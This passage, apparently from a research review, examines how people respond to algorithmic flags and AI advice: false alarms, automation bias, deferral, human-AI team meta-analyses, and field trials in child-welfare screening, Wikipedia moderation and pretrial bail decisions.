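The two faulty alarms were each right in 48 of the 80 trials, but they had very different effects. The results for the miss-prone alarm matched the theory. Students with this alarm reacted to it as fast as students with the perfect one. They also watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures the alarm missed, though their joystick work suffered somewhat.

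Students with the other alarm rarely ignored it when it was correct, but they took about four times as long to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Checking made sense, because only 40 of the 72 alarms were real. Even so, these students were slower and less accurate than those who had no alarm.

In this group, false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance. The alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their joystick work during those silences was clearly worse than that of students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Misses seemed to damage only reliance. That finding is weaker because each group had only seven or eight students, so a small effect on compliance could easily have gone undetected.

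The explanation Dixon and colleagues suggest, that people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss, can't be complete. In a later experiment, sixty students in Israel searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each image, they saw a red cue ("target") or a green cue ("no target"). They learned after every image whether they had answered correctly, so a wrong green cue was as easy to notice as a wrong red one. When red cues were right 95% of the time, the students also trusted the green ones, but when red cues were right only 75% of the time, they gave the green ones no clear weight. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Making the green cues less reliable had no detectable effect on how students treated the red ones. The students may have been more afraid of overlooking a target than of reporting one that wasn't there.

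For an agency, this means that a lower threshold may catch less extra harm than the classifier's error rates suggest, because staff may respond more slowly to every flag. Their distrust of the classifier when it raises no flag could be useful, though. In the Illinois experiment this distrust only wasted attention, but a caseworker who still reads unflagged referrals carefully may find some of the harm the classifier missed.

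### When harm is rare

Half of the trials in both experiments contained something to find, which is far more than most people who review flags can expect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

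A classifier can reduce this problem by raising the share of harmful cases among those that people see, from 1% to 15% in the running example. The effect is more worrying when someone checks a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed. In the same example, only about one in 1,000 unflagged cases is harmful, so a reviewer may overlook some of the few in the sample, which would make the classifier appear more sensitive than it is.

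### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated signal against other evidence, or without looking for any. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

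| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The figures overstate the damage wrong advice does compared with no advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the numbers in the first column. The researchers also chose the errors themselves instead of using a real AI system, so the experiment is good evidence that trusted advice can override what experts see for themselves, but it doesn't show how often that happens in a clinic.

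A radiography experiment came closer to measuring the effect of advice itself, because participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. According to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, its advice would help participants on average as long as it was right more than about a quarter of the time, or about 42% of the time for students. In practice, people would probably stop trusting the AI long before its accuracy fell that low.

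People can also pay too little attention to good advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard, described a study of 227 radiologists in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI model ranked chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists did, but giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI less weight than it deserved. So we can't assume that reviewers will always defer to a flag or always resist it.

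### When the system declines to answer

One way to try to keep wrong advice from misleading people is to hide the advice most likely to be wrong, which is called deferral or selective prediction. Developers often evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a person who gets no advice on a case will decide as if the system didn't exist.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure and chose which treatments to give. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record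 to establish the correct diagnoses.

Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a score from 0 to 100 for every condition, including wrong scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. Before they could continue, they had to confirm that this message meant the patient might or might not have the condition.

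The main results cover only the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the researchers had marked for withholding. Nearly all of these were wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given (false-positive rate) | Needed treatments omitted (false-negative rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI, wrong scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI, wrong scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

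Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and omit more needed ones. Withholding those scores brought unneeded treatment back to the level without AI, presumably because clinicians no longer saw a high score for a disease the patient didn't have. But they still omitted 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a score for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, despite the instructions. Or the remaining scores may have drawn their attention to those diseases and away from the one with no score. In either case the missing score affected the decision, much as the absence of an alarm does.

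Deferral greatly reduced unneeded treatment compared with showing the wrong scores and left omissions about the same, so it looks better however anyone weighs the two errors. But compared with having no AI, its only effect was to add omissions, which Jabbour and colleagues think may be the more dangerous error for these patients.

The comparison with no AI is also the less reliable of the two. The researchers randomised clinicians between the two versions of the AI, but every clinician saw the patients without AI first. Omissions rose by about the same amount in both groups, so some of the rise could have come from tiredness or impatience late in a 20-minute survey. The design also favoured deferral, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some of the errors.

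Practice with such tools may help. Clinicians who had already used them at work omitted 2 percentage points more treatments under deferral than without AI, while the others omitted 13 points more. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with most harm flags.

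People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

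The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
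| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Somebody who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI, and will often overrule it when it is right.

Tasks that involved choosing between options, as judging a flag does, showed losses on average (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed gains that were not statistically significant.

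These results don't show that agencies should take people out of the process. Agencies seldom know in advance whether their staff or their classifier performs better. In Durham, the custody officers and the tool turned out to be almost equally accurate. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including just to prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy falls.

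The same team has since built a version of its analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and among those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The new analysis leaves out simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to language models that moderate posts than to a points system used in court. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, but the close match with the earlier result, which came from almost entirely different studies, is reassuring.

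Some studies are exceptions to the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, did substantially better than GPT-4o alone, even though the model was better than the average person. The gains did not come only from people copying its answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the poor average result partly reflects how researchers design experiments. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when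 the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This suggests that an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive unless people can find out that the advice was bad.

No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, their argument is less encouraging for harm flags than for AI in general. Because of selective labels, judges and moderators seldom find out whether they were right, so experiments without feedback may be closer to their actual working conditions.

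The best way to divide the work between people and AI is also unsettled. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Rajpurkar similarly proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. But Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This work doesn't settle which arrangement would suit a child-protection agency or a social network.

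### Showing uncertainty

A designer can show how doubtful a piece of advice is instead of hiding it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Such a display can only help if the stated confidence matches the AI's accuracy, and the moderation models that Hu tested were overconfident. Even an accurate display may not be enough. In Rajpurkar's study, AI advice helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made clinicians' performance worse. Rajpurkar would therefore show AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure themselves. Jabbour's results are a reason for caution, since people may also draw conclusions from missing advice.

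### Survey answers and real decisions

Random assignment is a great strength of these experiments because, if clinicians who see wrong scores make more mistakes than similar clinicians who don't, the scores are almost certainly the cause. Researchers can also change one detail at a time to find out why. An agency could not get the same evidence from its own caseworkers, because it would have to deliberately give them wrong scores about real families.

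The drawback of these experiments is that participants decide under unusual conditions. Jabbour's clinicians received a $50 gift card, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. On a ward, they might be more careful or more hurried. They also had to work from a written case, whereas the caseworker in Pittsburgh could visit the family and keep ringing the drug-treatment centre. An experiment that gives people only a file and a score will tend to underestimate what they can add. It may also overstate problems that training would fix, since 70% of the clinicians had never used such a tool in their practice.

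Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomised experiment on real decisions, though these were about university admissions rather than harm. They built two models to predict who would get into a selective American university. The models were about equally good overall but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They never saw both scores or any measure of uncertainty, so the experiment tested whether an arbitrary difference in the score changed the decision, not whether a warning about uncertainty would.

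Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the two scores did not have consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so showing the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

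The experiment can't show whether the officers gave the score hardly any weight or used it but disregarded small differences. They were experienced, they had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide for directing their attention. A screener who sees a "mandatory screen-in" label is under much more pressure to comply. Admissions decisions also have no agreed right answer, so even a precise estimate would not have shown whether the officers were wise to resist the score.

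## Field studies: caseworkers, judges and moderators

After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a software fault sometimes showed hotline workers the wrong score. When the tool looked up facts about a family, such as its history with the child-welfare system, the database could return a zero instead of the true figure. No agency would deliberately show workers wrong scores for real families, but the county found and disclosed the fault, so researchers could study what experienced workers do with a wrong score when a child's safety may depend on the decision.

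### Correcting a wrong score

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale.

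Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which referrals to investigate. Among referrals displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The extra visits seem to have been worthwhile. Caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score in that range was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

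Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. In most of the range, they investigated overestimated referrals about as often as correctly scored ones. The exception was at the top, where the tool added the "mandatory screen-in" label and only a supervisor could approve leaving the family alone. The county investigated 66% of all the referrals with that label and 57% of those that should not have had it. So people did reject some of the wrong flags, but they still acted on more than half of them. (Some of those visits may have been sensible anyway. A family whose correct placement score was 17 missed the threshold by one point.)

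"Correct" here means only what the tool would have shown without the fault, and that score can still be wrong about the child. The workers also need not have noticed the fault. They could open the same records the tool had misread, so a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families whose risk it underestimated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers were not ignoring the tool. After it arrived, the county still investigated about 45% of all referrals, but its investigation rate for referrals that qualified for the label rose from 58% to 71%. That is good evidence that something changed. But workers investigated qualifying referrals at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, which is harder to explain. If the label caused the rise, families who lost it because of the fault should have been investigated at a rate closer to 58%.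 Perhaps the fault affected an unusual group of families, or the hotline changed in some other way that month, although the researchers found no sign of a change in policy.

The error was also easy to correct, because the true information was in a database that the workers knew how to read. They had all learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would check as carefully. A worker is much less likely to correct an error caused by something nobody recorded, like the neighbour who looked after Lola before school.

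Catching some wrong scores doesn't show that the tool improved decisions overall. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the county's independent evaluation found that the tool "increased accuracy for children screened-in for investigation" but may have slightly reduced accuracy for children the county did not investigate.

### What a flag does to an edit on Wikipedia

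Wikipedia offers a cleaner natural experiment, with much lower stakes. Volunteers check each other's edits and undo, or "revert", the bad ones. A machine-learning system estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. Volunteers who switch on a set of filters see coloured flags beside edits that score above certain thresholds: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging".

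*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used these thresholds to estimate the effect of flags in 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Wikipedia's developers had set the thresholds somewhat arbitrarily and occasionally moved them. An edit that scores just above a threshold is therefore about as likely to be damaging as one that scores just below it, but only the first is flagged. If the share of reverted edits jumps at the threshold, the flag is probably the reason. The study applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, only to edits within 0.03 of a threshold and allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase.

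On the English edition, the share of edits that volunteers reverted jumped from nearly 6% just below the yellow threshold to about 17% just above it. At the orange threshold the share rose from about 25% to 47%, and at the red one from about 73% to 80%. The 80% figure is the least reliable, because on some editions programs revert edits above the red threshold without any human judgement.

The effect also depended on who had made the edit. Volunteers can see whether an editor has an account and whether the editor has created a profile, known as a user page. People without either tend to attract suspicion, and newcomers often have no user page. These are the estimated shares of edits that volunteers reverted near the yellow threshold:

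| Editor | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Account, but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers were about three times as likely to revert an edit by someone without an account as a similarly scored edit by an account holder. The flag greatly narrowed that gap, mostly by drawing attention to account holders whose edits volunteers had previously overlooked. But among account holders, it widened the gap between newcomers and established editors. An agency therefore can't assume that a flag will make treatment more equal for every group.

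More reverts are an improvement only if the edits deserved to be reverted, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a rough test, counting a revert as controversial if a third person later undid it. The share of controversial reverts fell slightly at the orange threshold for editors without accounts, from 3.1% to 2.8%. They detected no change for newcomers with accounts.

The researchers read the fall in the share of reverts that were contested as a sign that flags made moderation fairer, but the total number of contested reverts probably went up. Of 1,000 edits by people without accounts just below the orange threshold, volunteers would revert 335, and others would contest about 10 of those reverts. Just above the threshold, volunteers would revert 502 and others would contest about 14, so an editor was more likely to have an edit reverted in a way that others contested. The measure may also make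 the flags look better than they are, since others can see the flag too and may let the revert stand because of it.

A jump at the threshold may occur simply because volunteers use the flags to choose which edits to read. Nobody can read every edit, and some damaging edits below the threshold probably survive because no one opens them. The study can't separate this effect from an effect on how people judge the edits they do read, so the jump doesn't show that volunteers followed the flag against their own judgement (automation bias).

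### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial with child-protection teams in one of Colorado's largest counties, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, predicting whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. For the other households, the screen showed no score. Each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

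Teams could choose whether to use the score, and they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Investigators did not see it. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure what happened to the children. This is a big advantage over counting placements, because a hospital can record a broken arm whether or not the county has visited the family.

The results for hospital visits, counted from 30 days after the first report, were:

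| Type of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

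The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. None of the six p-values is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

Grimon and Mills put more weight on an index that combines all six outcomes, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the outcomes before the trial, but not this way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values as high as 0.100. The share of children with extremely high index values, which mostly reflect repeated hospital visits, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. That result is statistically stronger, but they had not planned the comparison in advance either.

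All six estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less than it seems because one visit can count in several rows. System outages provided another useful check, because they kept the team from seeing the score for 11% of the children who should have had one. Those children fared about the same as the group without scores, as we would expect if the score itself was responsible for the improvement.

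The trial found no significant effect on new reports about the same children or on removals. It was far too small to give a useful estimate for removals, with only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change. The lack of a clear fall in new reports is more surprising. Grimon and Mills suggest that reports are a noisy measure of harm, and they found that police reports, which tend to be more reliable, fell by 12.5%. But that fall could easily be chance (p = 0.20), and they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

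### Better choices without following the score

The teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate the families with high scores. At first glance, they seem to have ignored the tool.

But the teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children they decided not to investigate had less harm later if the team had seen their scores (by 0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found injuries on about 11% when the team had the score and 6% when it didn't.

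Grimon and Mills think the score saved work by summarising the family's history, which let the teams spend their time on what had changed. The workers could have looked up most of that history themselves, and the score contained nothing about the new allegation. The meeting notes give some support to this explanation. When the score was available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in harder cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

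This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that from the random assignment. The researchers chose the word lists with this explanation in mind, and a few more mentions of custody could accompany many kinds of change. They say they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding people to think about the family's past. They also suggest that workers may have considered how much a visit would help, as well as how high the risk was.

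The score may also have changed how teams treated Black children. Teams that didn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. Among teams that saw it, the rates were about the same. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but that result came from a problem with a statistical command. The corrected estimates still show narrower gaps, but the change is not statistically significant.

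### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The law did not allow the Colorado county to let the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They took the children whose teams had seen no score and supposed that the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. Where the algorithm and the team would have made the same choice, the hospital records already contain the outcome. The other cases need assumptions:

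| Team's choice | Algorithm's choice | Assumed outcome if the algorithm had decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Leave alone | The child would have been no worse off |
| Leave alone | Investigate | The child's recorded harm, minus an assumed benefit from the visit |

The assumption in the first row favours the algorithm, since some of those children probably needed the visit. For the second row, Grimon and Mills tried a wide range of benefits. The teams with scores did better than the simulated algorithm as long as the assumed benefit of a visit was less than a one standard deviation reduction in harm. That is a large reduction, about twice the difference in harm between children whom the county placed in foster care and the rest. However, the difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant.

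Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. They compared the combination with people alone in a randomised study, but they only simulated the algorithm working alone. The simulation assumes that every visit has the same benefit, and it finds no clear winner. It is safer to conclude that the algorithm alone would have had no obvious advantage over the combination, even with one assumption favouring it.

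They also asked whether the county should have made investigation the default for the highest scores, as Allegheny County did. When teams had no access to scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. A default might have caught many of those children. When teams could see the scores, the figure was only 0.1, so a default could have prevented much less. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.070), but it is still a good reason to try showing people a score before requiring them to act on it.

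The simulation does suggest one drawback of automation. Choosing families by score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers chose by themselves.

### How caseworkers talk about a score

Recordings from another Colorado county help explain why a score might not change many decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, where teams discussed 207 referrals soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see the scores. These teams discussed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial view before looking at the score.

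If the score agreed with the caseworkers, they moved on. One said that it "makes sense", and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision. Scores in the middle of the scale got little attention. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless".

That reaction comes partly from misreading the scale. The score ranks children and is not a percentage, so a 12 doesn't mean that the risk is a little over half. In Douglas County, fewer than 5% of children with a score below 9 went on to a placement, and even among those with a 20, only 35% did. A middling score was therefore some evidence that placement was unlikely. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

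When team members disagreed with the score, they usually found reasons to discount it. One team decided not to investigate a family that scored 19, reasoning that the old concerns were "from the past" and that the county had already looked into them. Some of the reasons were sound, because the model had no information about the new report and could not account for a recent divorce or a fresh injury. Others were based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records.

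Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. Both decisions became more cautious, and in both cases the score led people to reconsider a doubt they already had.

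The researchers also found no association between the score and the decision to investigate, which they take as confirmation that scores seldom changed minds. This is weaker support than it seems, because the Colorado trial also found no association but did find signs of better choices. A score can therefore matter without making people investigate more high-scoring families. Most people in these meetings also had little training on the tool, knew that researchers were recording them and worked with a model that the county has since updated. The transcripts are excellent evidence of how people reason about a score, but because they cover only 207 referrals from one county, they can't show whether children were better off.

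### More intervention at the highest scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, using the usual case records and, in some cases, a risk score as well. With the score, children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to receive services and more likely to go into foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

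Designers of such tools usually hope for this pattern, in which help goes to the children at most risk and fewer new reports follow. But extra foster care placements might explain some of the fall in reports, even if some of those placements were unnecessary, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. Allegheny County has its own doubts about using reports as a measure. It stopped predicting them in later versions of its tool because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

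Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. This finding and the Colorado results somewhat ease the fear that a score built on old decisions must make unequal treatment worse.

### Advice to a judge

The Public Safety Assessment, the points system that produces the pretrial violence flag, did little to improve the judge's decisions in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 cases from that trial, about 40% of the total. For a random half of arrests, the judge saw the scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a promise to return. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 70% of cases where the judge did not. So the advice had some influence, but the judge made about as many mistakes with it as without it.

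Selective labels make it impossible to count all of those mistakes, but the random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between the groups. Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 700, and 100 of them offend. With advice, the judge releases 720, and again 100 offend. Because chance decided who went into each group, both contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Call this number N. In each group, 100 of these people are released, so the judge correctly requires bail from the other N − 100. The judge requires bail from 300 people without advice and 280 with it, so the advice leads to 20 fewer false positives, whatever N is. In the real data, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

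The research team also compared the judge with the points system alone. No judge had followed the system in every case, so the team could only calculate its best and worst possible results. The system recommended bail more often than the judge required it, in about 37% of cases compared with 25%. It would have produced more false positives without clearly reducing misses. The team also tested Llama 3, an older language model, giving it the same facts about each defendant. It was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes.

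These comparisons depend on what counts as a mistake. Only about 5% of the defendants went on to commit a new violent offence, so if violence is the only harm that matters, a system that recommends bail for 37% of defendants must wrongly flag at least about 30% of them. But the recommendation also reflects missed court dates, other crimes and how much risk the county will tolerate. The result is a good argument against applying the recommendation automatically in Dane County. It is weaker evidence that the scores themselves predict badly, and recommending bail less often might have changed the comparison.

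The setting is also very narrow, since one judge in one county made all the decisions. The researchers describe their analysis as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final result. Cash bail also does not always lead to jail, because some people pay it and go home.

Other studies of judges have also found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools for pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They separate three questions that are often confused: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. For example, a tool could predict better than judges but fail to improve their decisions because they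 override it in the wrong cases.

Judges often override these tools, but the review found little evidence about when that helps. In Dane County, the judge's overrides were not detectably better or worse when the judge was shown the recommendation. The review is not systematic and most of its evidence is American, so it may have missed exceptions.

### Why the results differ

The workers in the Colorado trial knew what the caller had just reported, which was important information that the algorithm lacked. The designers had deliberately limited the model to history, and the workers understood that. In Allegheny County, too, workers had the call and the full records. A judge may notice things that no points system records, such as remorse, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can also be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's manner. Extra information improves decisions only if it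 helps more than the noise that comes with it hurts. The points system mostly uses criminal history, which judges can often see for themselves, so it may have given them little new information.

Group discussion may also help. A caseworker on a team has to defend a decision to several colleagues, while a judge can disagree with a recommendation without discussing it. Grimon and Mills found somewhat larger improvements in fairness in bigger teams, but no clear difference in how much harm the score prevented. Team size was not randomized. Discussion alone can't be enough, because the teams in Douglas County talked at length and hardly ever changed their minds.

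The timing of the score might explain that contrast better. In the trial, teams heard the allegation read out, looked at the score and then deliberated, whereas teams in Douglas County deliberated before they saw the score. They had already reached a decision by then, and may have defended it by explaining away scores that surprised them. This is a guess, since the two counties differed in other ways, but it fits what the caseworkers said.

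Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers chose to measure. If Grimon and Mills had counted only new reports, they would have found no significant benefit. If Baron and colleagues had counted only placements, their trial would have shown that the score made supervisors intervene more, but not whether children were safer. The Dane County analysis assumes a judge's job is to predict misconduct, although a judge may have other reasons for requiring bail. The Allegheny study mainly compares workers' decisions with the corrected score, so it counts agreement with the tool in their favor.

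The effect of a flag also depends on what people can do about it and how often they can do it. Child-protection agencies can visit only so many families. In both Allegheny County and the Colorado trial, the share of referrals they investigated stayed the same, so a flag could only change which families they visited. On Wikipedia, where a volunteer can undo an edit in seconds and anyone can restore it, flags greatly increased the number of reverts. People will probably act more readily on a doubtful flag when the action is easy and reversible, as they should under the rule for when to act. Northampton County is a partial exception, since the score there led to more foster care, which is about as serious an action as a county can take.

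### What the trials have not tested

None of the three trials varied how often the classifier was wrong, whereas Dixon and colleagues did vary this for their alarms in the laboratory. The closest equivalent in the field is the fault in Allegheny County, but its errors were not assigned at random. So there is no direct evidence on how much more harm a county would prevent with a better model, or on whether its staff would start ignoring the flags if false positives doubled.

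The trials also tested a score or a recommendation that people were free to ignore. None randomly assigned a label that makes disagreement harder, such as "mandatory screen-in". None let an algorithm decide alone either, so every claim about full automation comes from a calculation based on assumptions.

The child-protection trials, which lasted 14 and 17 months, were also too short to show the long-term effects of using a score, and many of the people in them had learned to judge families without one. Workers who have always had a score may lose the habit of reading the file, or never acquire it. A county could study this by hiding the score for a random share of cases every year and checking whether decisions on those cases get worse.

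Counties could run other experiments cheaply. A county could randomly decide whether a team sees the score before or after it discusses the family, or whether the screen shows a score such as 12 or the percentage of children with that score who are later placed in care. Either experiment could help explain why similar tools seem to have had more effect in one Colorado county than in another, without giving anyone a wrong score.

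## Case records: a warning not passed on and people wrongly flagged

Most of the evidence about a company's decision whether to tell the police about a possible killer comes from single cases that reached the news or the courts. Nobody can run a trial that makes this decision at random. Case records can show how a failure happened but hardly ever how often failures happen, because reporters and lawyers seldom look into a flag that somebody handled well.

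### Tumbler Ridge

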